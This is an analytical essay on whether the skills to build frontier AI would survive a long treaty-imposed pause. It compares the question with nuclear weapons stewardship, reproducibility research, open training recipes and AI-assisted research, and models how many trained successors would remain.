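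Reviewers disagree about how well the present generation of designers can manage without tests. In slides marking 25 years without tests, Los Alamos National Laboratory credits computing, inspection and non-nuclear experiments with keeping the weapons safe and reliable. A National Academies committee concluded in 2012 that the laboratories were better able to look after the weapons without tests than an earlier committee had expected in 2002. Scheber (2025), writing for a defence think tank, argues that skills have atrophied, that the laboratories rely too heavily on simulation, and that inexperienced designers need experiments to develop judgement. When Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff in 1993, one predicted that far too many people would be willing to certify weapons on little or no data.

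The laboratories have an interest in saying that stewardship works, while designers who miss testing have reason to say it doesn't. Only a nuclear test could settle the question. AI builders would no longer have this problem once the pause ended, because a restart team could try a full-scale training run and see whether it worked. A failed run would be expensive, but the team could learn from it and try again. Judging whether a powerful new model is safe would be more like the nuclear case, because nobody would want to learn from an accident that it wasn't.

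Present-day weapons scientists also have a narrower job than the designers of the 1980s. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied them, describes laboratories training young scientists to maintain devices they cannot test, where even a new glue in an old weapon can alarm a design team. Doing that job well is little evidence that they could design a new weapon. Likewise, people who spent thirty years running and inspecting the AI models of 2026 might understand them very well and still struggle to train a new one.

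### MacKenzie and Spinardi's case for "uninvention"

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could, in a limited sense, uninvent the bomb, contrary to the usual view.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can store in documents or computer files and pass on without meeting. If explicit knowledge were enough to design a weapon, the ability would last as long as the documents. But if designers also need tacit knowledge, the last of them could die without passing it on during a long enough break. MacKenzie gives two generations as an example. A government that wanted the weapon back would then have to reinvent much of it, even with the old records.

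The two sociologists' first evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The sociologists recounted in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

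In interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, designers described relying on a feel for which calculations to trust, built up over years of comparing predictions with results. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". New designers took five years to become useful, by one account, and perhaps ten to train fully. Even then, senior colleagues reviewed their proposals, sometimes so harshly that the proposer cried. The judgement therefore depended partly on the group, and one remaining designer could not have preserved all of it.

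The last kind of evidence is how long other countries took to build the bomb. The Soviet Union got a detailed description of the first American bomb from a spy and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain needed five, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries were trying to copy a design they knew had worked, but they still had to redo much of the original work.

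This evidence is much stronger for a delay than for a permanent loss. Each country built a bomb within several years, even those that started with no veteran designers. As MacKenzie concedes, these development times are also a poor measure of how long it takes to recover tacit knowledge, because they include the time spent producing nuclear material and depend on how urgently each government wanted a bomb.

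The two sociologists raise several of the main objections themselves. Knowing that something is possible makes it easier to do again, people in civilian industries have some of the same skills, and a cruder weapon might need less judgement than the sophisticated ones their interviewees had worked on. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible design from published sources, which suggests that the written record can make up for much missing experience.

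The interviewees might also have exaggerated. Many were fighting a test ban at the time, and saying that nobody could replace their judgement helped the case for continued testing. MacKenzie replies that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had most to gain from saying that software was enough. That is a fair reply, but all these people worked in the same laboratories and could have shared a flattering view of their craft. Spinardi later acknowledged in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (1998) that people can always dispute how much tacit knowledge matters, and that their positions tend to follow their interests.

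Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats forgetting how to build nuclear weapons as only one part of giving them up for good. Governments would also have to dismantle the institutions and supply of materials behind the weapons, and change how people think about them. Similarly, if an AI pause left the chips and commercial demand in place, people would likely start relearning how to build frontier AI as soon as the law allowed, or even before then.

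### How far the comparison with AI goes

There were fewer than a hundred nuclear designers, but there may be 5,000 to 10,000 experienced AI builders. The nuclear case therefore resembles an AI pause only if the crucial group is as small as David Luan's figure of 150. If that group numbers in the thousands, a few retirements in one specialism would matter much less, and a government would have many more potential teachers.

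Newcomers to AI are also easier to find and train. Nuclear weapons work requires American citizenship and often a high security clearance, and designers cannot discuss the details with outsiders. In the late 1990s a third or more of graduate students in several relevant subjects came from abroad, so the laboratories could not recruit them for this work. AI companies hire from all over the world, and people who build AI have published a good deal of what they know. A beginner can practise on a rented computer, while weapons scientists need experimental facilities that only a government can afford. Some of this practice could continue during a pause on MIRI's terms without anyone organising it.

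Nuclear weapon designers had a great advantage because the government wanted their skill to survive. When President Clinton announced that he would seek a permanent test ban, he also required the laboratories to stay ready to resume testing. The MIRI draft, by contrast, forbids governments to support or teach prohibited research. If governments applied this ban strictly, AI builders might retire without training successors, and a pool of thousands would run out only a few years later than a pool of hundreds.

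Even with all that money and official support, the laboratories could keep veterans teaching for only one working lifetime. Today's designers learned from people who had tested weapons, but the next generation will learn mostly from people who never did. A fifty-year AI pause would be long enough that new AI developers, too, would learn mostly from people who had never built a frontier system.

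## Whether successors could learn from the written record

Successors without experienced teachers would depend on what the builders had left in writing. They could learn how a language model works from a textbook and follow a complete recipe for training a mid-sized one. But the leading laboratories have published very little about how they train their largest models.

### Papers, recipes, weights and laboratory files

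A fully open recipe contains much more than the principles and results found in papers and textbooks. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released their training data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the finished models. They report that the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. About 47 of those days, including time lost to crashes, went on pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text. These figures exclude the research that produced the recipe.

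Other teams have since published training recipes. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that also accept images and sound. They look back on the main training run and describe engineering problems and how the team solved them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives the data mixtures, settings and checkpoints for a 16-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on AMD chips.

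None of these models is at the frontier. Xu and colleagues say fully open models still trail those released only as weights, and are becoming rarer as development gets more complex and expensive. A pause on the MIRI draft's terms would also stop students from repeating the larger runs. The estimates below use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Training tokens | Operations | Under the MIRI draft |
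|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 6 trillion | 2.5×10^23 | Allowed with approval |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 5.8 trillion | 1.1×10^24 | Prohibited |
| Apertus 1.0, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 7.2×10^23 | Allowed with approval |
| Apertus 1.0, 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 | Prohibited |

The larger Olmo 3 model is only about a tenth over the limit, so a slightly shorter training run would be legal. But students could not legally turn the small Apertus 1.0 model into Apertus 1.5, because that took 4 trillion more tokens, or about 1.9×10^23 operations, nearly twice what the draft allows for further training of an old model.

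Even a fully documented training recipe can depend on other models and datasets. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced four unusually well-documented releases and found 1,060 such dependencies, in chains up to eight steps long. In several cases the developers had not known about them. Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model, generated some of Olmo 3's training examples and graded Olmo 3's answers at another stage. Some of the training data for DR Tulu, a research assistant, goes back to Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose weights Anthropic has not released. Successors with the saved data could repeat the recipe without these older models, but they would need the models, or substitutes, to change it.

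Released weights show that a result is possible and give successors a working model to study, but they do not reveal how it was made. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 model releases for 24 kinds of information about pretraining. Releases with open weights but little else provided 5.2 of the 24 on average, compared with 16.1 for fully open ones. Much of that gap results from the method, because the paper sorted releases partly by whether their code and data were available. More worrying, documentation got worse in 11 of 24 pairs of successive releases and better in six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. Meta listed the data sources for its first Llama model and each source's share, but published no equivalent list for later versions.

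Researchers sometimes publish the recipe for training a model without the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives recipes and results for 48 models whose weights the team could not release, so anyone who wants those models has to train them again.

Closed laboratories do not publish the details of how they build their models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, omits the model's size, architecture, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Records of failed experiments may be the most useful information these companies withhold. Epoch AI found that most of the computing power OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments. A list of the ideas that did not work would save successors from trying them again, but companies have little reason to publish one. If any record exists, it is in logs, internal reports and old messages between staff.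 A company could delete these when a pause closed its training division, or lose them in a bankruptcy. Requiring laboratories to deposit copies in a secure archive on the first day of a pause would cost much less than rediscovering what the records contained.

### Why papers last longer than code

Age alone does not seem to make a paper harder to use. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes Edward Raff's attempts to reimplement the methods in 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%), and the year of publication made no detectable difference. This is encouraging for researchers who would have to work from 2026 papers in 2056. He usually attributed his failures to unclear writing, a missing step or an unreported setting.

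Reproducing a paper could take a long time. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) estimates that 90 of Raff's successful attempts took a median of 54 days and a mean of 219, though he did not work on each paper continuously. The longest effort in the original study took four and a half years.

Help from authors seemed to make a large difference. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, and he reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Their help may not explain the whole difference, because authors who answer email may also write more clearly, and Raff suggests that getting a reply may have made him try harder. He reproduced 139 of the other 205 papers (68%) without help. If he wrote mainly when he was stuck, as seems likely, the 50 papers were harder than average. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*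 (2021) mentions a smaller effect in earlier work, in which researchers reproduced 33% of results alone and 43% with authors' help. For the hardest papers, though, an author's help may decide whether an attempt succeeds, and after a fifty-year pause hardly any authors would be alive to give it.

Raff never reproduced a paper that required a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. He wondered whether the software was too immature or the papers left out too much about how the clusters were set up, but he could not tell which. This failure is especially relevant to frontier models, which always need a very large cluster. Still, Raff worked alone, and software for training on many chips has improved greatly since he stopped in 2017.

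Code ages faster than prose because it depends on other software that keeps changing. For its *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge*, the journal ReScience invited scientists to rerun the code behind papers they had published before 2010, with as few changes as possible. The organisers expected most attempts to fail. By August 2020, 35 researchers had put forward 43 papers and written 28 reports. The journal had published 13 of the reports, 11 of which described a success. In Slashdot's *Will Your Code Run Ten Years From Now?* (2020), the organiser Nicolas Rougier says that most participants got their code to run, but "it was not without pain". He tried to rerun one of his own programs, then 32 years old, on a vintage Apple IIe.

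These volunteers were running their own code and could choose an easy case. In *ten year reproducibility challenge* (2020), one participant admits to picking a paper partly because its analyses looked compact and quick to run. Strangers have less success with the code. Hinsen and Rougier (2021), in *ReScience*, cite a study in which Collberg and colleagues looked for the code behind 402 papers on computer systems and could build it for only 48.3%. Researchers' reasons for not sharing their code included bad backups and the departure of the programmer. Hinsen and Rougier also quote Ian Holmes's joke about research code that anyone can download: "Good luck downloading the only postdoc who can get it to run". Putting code in a notebook alongside an explanation does not solve the problem. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* reports that Pimentel and colleagues tested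 more than 860,000 public notebooks, of which about 24% ran to the end.

If a method was described well, successors could recover it even without the code. Hinsen and Rougier recount how Rougier and a doctoral student rebuilt a published model of decision-making in the brain. The original program was a disorganized set of about a hundred files, and the published description was ambiguous in places. Rebuilding it took three months of hard work, and the new version was 200 lines long. Successors would have a much easier time where both code and data survive. For 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, the chance of reproducing a result is, by one estimate, 86% with both and 33% with the data alone.

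Engineers also tune training code to particular chips. Instella-MoE shows that a team can train a capable model without Nvidia's hardware, but its builders knew the current chips and could ask the people who made them. Successors might have to move code written for the H100 onto a chip designed decades later, with nobody left who remembered why the code was written that way. A strict pause would slow changes in hardware by restricting work on better AI chips. Archivists could also store the complete software environment with each recipe, so that successors at least had a version that once worked.

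### Whether a ban could remove the record

A government might also destroy parts of the record on purpose. A treaty stricter than the MIRI draft could order websites to take down what people had already published. That would be easy to start, because many of the open models are on one site, Hugging Face. It hosts the Apertus weights and all the weights released with *Physics of Language Models*.

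Removing every copy would be much harder. Olmo 3's source data comes to 9 trillion tokens, or about 36 terabytes at four bytes per token, which fits on two or three large hard disks. The weights of the 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, small enough for a memory stick. Some copies are also meant to last for centuries. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, runs an archive with advertised lifespans of up to 500 years and possibly 10,000, according to *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020). The archive may not last that long, but a fifty-year pause would be much shorter than either figure.

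A purge would work better on the laboratories' private files than on published work, because few people can copy the private files and inspectors could find them. It would therefore destroy most of the written record of training at full scale and leave the public instructions for training mid-sized models largely intact. This might suit a government that wanted the pause to last, but it would make a legitimate restart slower and riskier. Locking the files away would preserve them for later and still keep them from most people trying to violate the pause.

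### Cases of learning without the original builders

The nearest thing to a controlled test is the Nth Country Experiment, in which young physicists at Lawrence Livermore designed a credible bomb from public information. The lab hired them soon after they finished their doctorates, and they had no classified knowledge of weapons. Three took part between 1964 and 1967, usually two at a time. When they wanted to test part of the design, they described the experiment in writing, and experienced staff told them what would have happened.

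The result weakens MacKenzie and Spinardi's case less than it might seem, because the young physicists never built anything and so avoided the practical problems that had made the Manhattan Project so large. They also had help that successors with only the written record would lack, because the people answering their questions had seen real tests. An accurate answer to "what would happen if we tried this?" can replace a lot of experience. AI successors could get such answers by running the experiment on a computer, but only at the scale the law allowed.

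DeepSeek is a more recent case of people catching up without having worked for the leaders. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on the company's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them for only about a year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he hires mainly new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people a few years out of university. Many of these young researchers were already experienced, with solid publication records.

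DeepSeek's staff had advantages that a pause would remove. They worked beside colleagues who had built the company's earlier models and could recruit from other Chinese laboratories. New papers and foreign open models came out every week. The hedge fund behind the company had already bought thousands of chips, so they could run large experiments and see what went wrong. Their success shows that a team can approach the frontier even if its members did not train at OpenAI or Google, but it is little evidence of how a team would do with no active practitioners to learn from.

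In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. It published the weights and a paper on the method, but not the training data or code. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect for less than $30, in a small model that played a number game. Hugging Face began an open project to recreate the missing data and code. Matching DeepSeek's results with a larger model was harder. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that its first attempt at the published method scored 30 on a mathematics test, against DeepSeek's 47. After working out several improvements, the team scored 50 with half as much training, and it released the code and data.

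So the published account was not enough by itself, but expert readers could fill in what was missing in about two months. These experts were already doing similar work, and they started from a pretrained model that another company had released. Starting from such a model may also have made some of the year's replications look more successful than they were. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when a company keeps its pretraining data secret, the model may already have seen the test questions. Rewarding it for the wrong things can then seem to work as well as rewarding it for correct answers. Everyone was also copying a method that was only a few weeks old, on the hardware its inventors had used. A successor after a thirty-year pause would have none of these advantages, except perhaps the pretrained model.

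### How long it takes to train a newcomer

AI companies have quickly turned outsiders into useful staff. OpenAI's residency for researchers and engineers from other fields lasts six months, and Google Brain's lasted a year. Anthropic has told applicants that about half of its technical staff had no machine-learning experience before they joined. Many academics also move into AI. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, counted about 919,000 changes of subfield by computer scientists and found that 54% were moves into AI. Publishing a paper on AI is much easier than training a frontier model, but people with a technical background can evidently change fields mid-career.

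Nearly all of these newcomers had experts around them, and *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* gives a reason to think this matters. In its economic model, if novices and experts meet too rarely, the economy enters a "Learning Breakdown", in which tacit knowledge is gradually lost from one generation to the next and growth eventually stops. The model is theoretical, and its novices lose contact with experts because machines take over their jobs, but a ban on the work would presumably have a similar effect.

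People in AI residencies become useful in six months to a year, compared with five years for weapons designers, but someone else is still responsible for the whole training run. Three years is a reasonable guess for how long a capable graduate would need to learn to take on that responsibility, given some experienced teachers and permission to train small models. With neither, a course of any length might not be enough.

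### What fifty new people a year would add

Suppose a government admits 50 people a year from the start of a pause, trains each for three years and loses 5% of them annually, during training and afterwards. If they join at 25 and retire at 65, the number of qualified successors after t years is

N(t) = 1,000 × (e^(−0.15) − e^(−0.05t))

for any t between 3 and 40. After that, retirements cancel out further growth. The formula ignores deaths, which would lower the later figures slightly.

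The successors' value depends on whether they are allowed to train models, and the table's fractions for the two cases are guesses. If small runs are legal, each successor counts as half of a fully practised builder, the same as a veteran who has spent the pause on small models. If successors can only read and study, each counts as a tenth.

| Length of pause | Veterans in related work, from a pool of 1,000 | Qualified successors | Equivalent in practised builders, small runs allowed | Equivalent, no training runs |
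|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 534 | 254 | 127 | 25 |
| 20 years | 261 | 493 | 246 | 49 |
| 30 years | 90 | 638 | 319 | 64 |
| 40 years | 0 | 725 | 363 | 73 |
| 50 years | 0 | 725 | 363 | 73 |

(The veterans' column assumes that small-scale machine learning is legal.)

Even this modest programme trains 200 people, enough for a restart team, in a little over eight years, and successors outnumber the veterans by about year 16. If the successors are allowed to train small models, they are equivalent to 200 practised builders by year 16. Without that practice they never reach the equivalent of 200, although they pass 50, the more optimistic size for a restart team, after about 20 years. Banning small runs would probably also make people leave faster, since few ambitious engineers want to study a craft they may never practise. If 10% left each year, only about 345 would remain after thirty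 years, equivalent to 35 practised builders on the same guess.

Permission to train small models therefore matters more in this example than the number of entrants. A government would have to admit 250 people a year without that permission to match 50 a year with it, and adding people who have only read about training probably would not produce anyone who can fix a broken training run.

The programme's start date determines who can teach. It would have about 140 trainees at any time and, with one veteran for every three trainees, would need 46 teachers. A pool of 1,000 veterans could supply that many until about year 33. A programme that started immediately would have three decades to hand over teaching to its best graduates, while one that started in year 35 would have perhaps two dozen veterans available, if they all agreed to teach.

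Later generations would learn from people who knew full-scale training only by description. Lu and colleagues mention the extreme case of Tasmania, whose people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing over several thousand years after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. In formal models, the loss results from a shrinking pool of learners. A training programme would have written records and would need to last only decades. But 50 people a year in a closed facility is a small pool, and an error taught to one class as fact might persist for a long time if nobody could run the experiment that would expose it.

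The programme would need an exemption from the MIRI draft's restrictions on teaching. Inspectors might reasonably object, because by the fourth decade there would be several hundred people who knew how to build frontier AI and whom a rogue government could recruit, whereas without the programme hardly anyone of working age would know how. Inspectors would at least have a list of the graduates, which they would not have for people who had taught themselves.

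### Problems that appear only at full scale

The written record is weakest on the largest runs, which is the strongest reason to doubt that successors could learn from it. The open recipes in the table above stop below 10^25 operations, a scale the startup Inflection had already reached in 2023. Runs beyond that size use more chips, so chip failures are more frequent and rare numerical errors have more chances to occur. Most of what builders know about these problems is in their heads and their employers' private files, and a programme that trains people only on small runs could not preserve it.

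People have already worked out how to build frontier AI once, starting with less knowledge than their successors would have. Successors would know that it was possible and roughly what design had worked. They could rediscover the rest by making the same mistakes again, and the effort this would take can be estimated very roughly.

If successors began with runs of 10^24 operations and scaled up to 10^27 in three tenfold steps, with two failed runs and one success at each step, the nine runs would need about 3.3×10^27 operations. Epoch AI calculated that the largest data centre of late 2025 could do 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. At that rate, the nine runs would take a little over eight months, with nine-tenths of that time spent on the last step. Ten failures at each step instead of two would raise the total to about two and a half years. People would also need time between runs to work out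 what had gone wrong. At six months a step, that would add another year and a half, so the whole process might take between two and four years. Both the number of failures and the time needed to diagnose them are guesses.

This estimate assumes that the team can tell when a run has failed. A crash is obvious, but a subtle bug may only make the model slightly worse than it should be, and a team that had never seen a successful run at that scale might accept the result. The old record would help at first, because successors could compare their model with the published scores and surviving weights of 2026, but they would have nothing to compare a more capable model with.

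Rediscovery is also a poor way to learn about safety, because it means waiting for accidents. The part of the record most worth saving may be the laboratories' files on how their models behaved when training went wrong, including unpublished incidents.

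## What surviving AI systems would preserve

Successors would have less to rediscover if they could question a model trained on the written record. Current models can explain papers, write training code and help fix bugs. The MIRI agreement would keep current AI applications available, so successors could still use these models after experienced builders had retired or changed careers. If the models could replace much of what those builders know, losing the builders would matter much less.

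### How much of the record a model retains

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the first stage of training as building a compressor. The model learns to predict a very large body of text, and most of its abilities come from that. But the weights are too small to hold all the text. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.8 trillion tokens, or about 23 terabytes at four bytes per token, and its weights take up 64 gigabytes, roughly 360 times less. A model is likely to retain an idea that appears in thousands of documents but lose a setting that appears in only one, so successors would still need the original papers.

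Surviving models would also contain little information about the largest training runs, because little about those runs is public. A laboratory could fix this by training an old model further on its private files. The MIRI draft allows up to 10^23 operations of such training, enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens. That is probably more text than a laboratory's staff have ever written.

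Surviving AI systems might even pass on some tacit knowledge. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,000 customer service agents. An AI assistant that had learned the habits of the best agents made novices and low-skilled workers 34% more productive, while the most experienced gained very little. But an AI system would have far fewer examples of frontier training to learn from, because customers bring the same problems every day and a laboratory does only a few full-scale training runs.

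AI agents, which carry out long tasks by writing and running code, could add detail to the record because their transcripts preserve reasoning that a person fixing a bug would mostly keep in her head. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If the company kept their transcripts, successors would have an unusually detailed account of everyday work at a frontier laboratory.

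### How much AI research the models of 2026 do

Much of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed tracking the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, Claude can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint adds that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

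OpenAI says it has an automated research intern, though this claim too is self-reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. But they rarely did high-level planning, and more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

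CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since examined Anthropic's internal data. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the rate of a year earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants.

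Employees with access to the most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the pace of progress. They may have overestimated, since the figure comes from interviews and informal polls, but work that AI cannot do quickly also limits overall progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

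Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, the company still has valuable know-how that a model trained on public text would lack. He also said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

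These measurements apply to a pause that starts now. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a pause that began after that might leave behind systems that could do most of the work of restarting frontier AI development.

### Replicating old research and judging new results

AI agents are already good at getting old research to run. In a test called CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Successors could hand much of the tedious work of reviving old code to an agent if the code and data survive.

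Rebuilding a result from the paper alone is harder. OpenAI's PaperBench, introduced in 2025, tests whether AI agents can do this for 20 machine-learning papers. The best agent at the time scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for the best model. The AI scores are out of date because the models of 2026 are far more capable, but the human score still shows that two days was not long enough for trained people to rebuild most of a paper.

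Agents seem weaker at deciding what a result means. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but they fit OpenAI's finding that agents rarely do the planning.

Poor judgement would hurt a restart less than it hurts new research, because an AI agent could keep trying until its results matched those of the 2026 models. This would hold at least until the team tried to surpass those models.

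People also need some expertise to use AI well. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that users who understood their subject better got better work from it. Brookings describes an experiment in which consultants who used AI on a task it could not solve did about 19 percentage points worse because they believed its confident wrong answers. Successors who had never seen a full-scale training run could easily make the same mistake.

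### How many fewer people a restart would need

Suppose a restart without AI takes 200 people, and AI reduces this number in proportion to the share of the work it does. The table shows how long a pool of 1,000 builders could still supply enough people, assuming, as before, retirement at 65 and a 5% transfer rate.

| Share of the work done by AI | People needed | First year with too few builders in related work |
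|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Year 25 |
| Half | 100 | Year 29 |
| Three-quarters | 50 | Year 33 |
| Nine-tenths | 20 | Year 38 |

AI that did nine-tenths of the work would extend the limit by only 13 years, because everyone in the model population is at least 65 by year 38. METR's estimate is closest to the second row, if doubling the pace with the same staff is equivalent to keeping the same pace with half the staff. Even that may overstate AI's contribution, since Anthropic was also hiring quickly.

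AI would make a bigger difference for successors than for the original builders, because new successors can keep being trained. If AI did half the work, a programme that admits 50 people a year and lets them train small models could supply a restart team after a little over eight years instead of 16. Graduates who had only read about training models would still not be enough after fifty years.

The proportional rule is too simple, because the last tenth of the work may require the most experience. Twenty people would also leave only two for each of the ten specialisms.

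### Models kept, restricted or deleted

If governments let people keep using old models for everything, successors would have a tutor and an engineering assistant throughout the pause, and so would anyone trying to break the rules. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. These checks would not show what people are using a model for, because a chip does much the same calculations whether the model is writing payroll software or inventing a better training method.

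Wide use of old models could also speed up the loss of experienced builders. If the models did most of the small-scale machine learning that the pause still allowed, companies would employ fewer people to do it. If that raised the transfer rate from 5% to 10%, the number of builders in related work after twenty years would be 96 instead of 261.

Governments could instead keep the models but bar them from AI research. Companies that run closed models could refuse requests for help with it and report people who kept asking. Successors would lose the models' help during the pause, but a government could restore it on the day research restarted. Deciding what counts as AI research would be difficult, because a question about splitting a calculation across many chips could also come from a climate scientist.

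The bar would hardly affect open models that people already have. The MIRI draft lets anyone own 16 H100 chips, which together have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it would take up roughly half of that memory.

Deletion would work only on closed models, since open weights have too many copies. Law-abiding countries would then have no AI to make up for the builders they lost, while a country that cheated could keep an open model. Deletion makes more sense for a government that never wants AI development to restart, or that fears the models themselves.

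### Keeping the weights usable for fifty years

The first GPT model came out in 2018, so nobody has kept one of these systems running for even ten years. The files should be easy to preserve. Disks wear out, but an archivist can copy 64 gigabytes to a new one in minutes and check that the copy is identical. A closed model is more likely to be lost because its owner goes bankrupt or loses the key to an encrypted copy than because a disk fails. A government could reduce that risk by holding copies in the same secure archive as the laboratories' private files.

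Chips will not last fifty years in constant use, but the MIRI draft allows factories to make replacements. Even without specialized chips, people could still run a mid-sized model slowly. A computer has to read all 64 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter model's weights to produce each token, so a desktop with enough memory that reads 100 gigabytes a second could produce between one and two tokens a second. A large closed model would need much better hardware, and someone would have to adapt its software as machines changed.

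The model's knowledge would also become outdated. In 2076, a model from 2026 would recommend software that nobody had used for decades. This would matter less if archivists had also saved that software, or if people had used the permitted further training to update the model.

### Whether young people would still learn the skill

A model that does a beginner's work can deprive the beginner of practice. Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* estimates what this might cost the American economy. Novices in his model do routine tasks for experts and pick up their skills along the way. If machines take over some of those tasks, annual growth in output per person eventually falls, in percentage points, by

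100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is the growth rate before automation (2%), a is the share of entry-level tasks automated, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65%), T is the length of each career stage (20 years), and θ describes how unevenly skill is spread among experts (0.5). Automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35 points. With 30% automated, output is around 7% higher within a decade but almost 20% lower after a century.

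Ide calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It leaves out new kinds of junior jobs and any help AI gives to innovation, and it is not specific to AI builders. But the delay between the gain and the loss matters for a long pause, because companies doing permitted machine learning could replace juniors with old models and notice no harm until the seniors retired. Brookings cites payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to other workers, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady.

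AI can also help people who missed early training by giving them advice that once took years of experience to acquire. In Ide's model, this makes up for part of the loss but also gives novices less reason to learn by doing. According to Brookings, university students already ask AI for the solution rather than a hint, and a commercial tutor that refused to give it would lose them to a competitor.

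A government training programme would have no customers to lose, so it could set its models to give hints and make trainees diagnose a faulty run themselves before seeing the answer. Instructors could also plant bugs in small training runs for trainees to find. Experienced builders would be best at designing these exercises because they know which faults are hardest to spot. They would have to design them before they retired.
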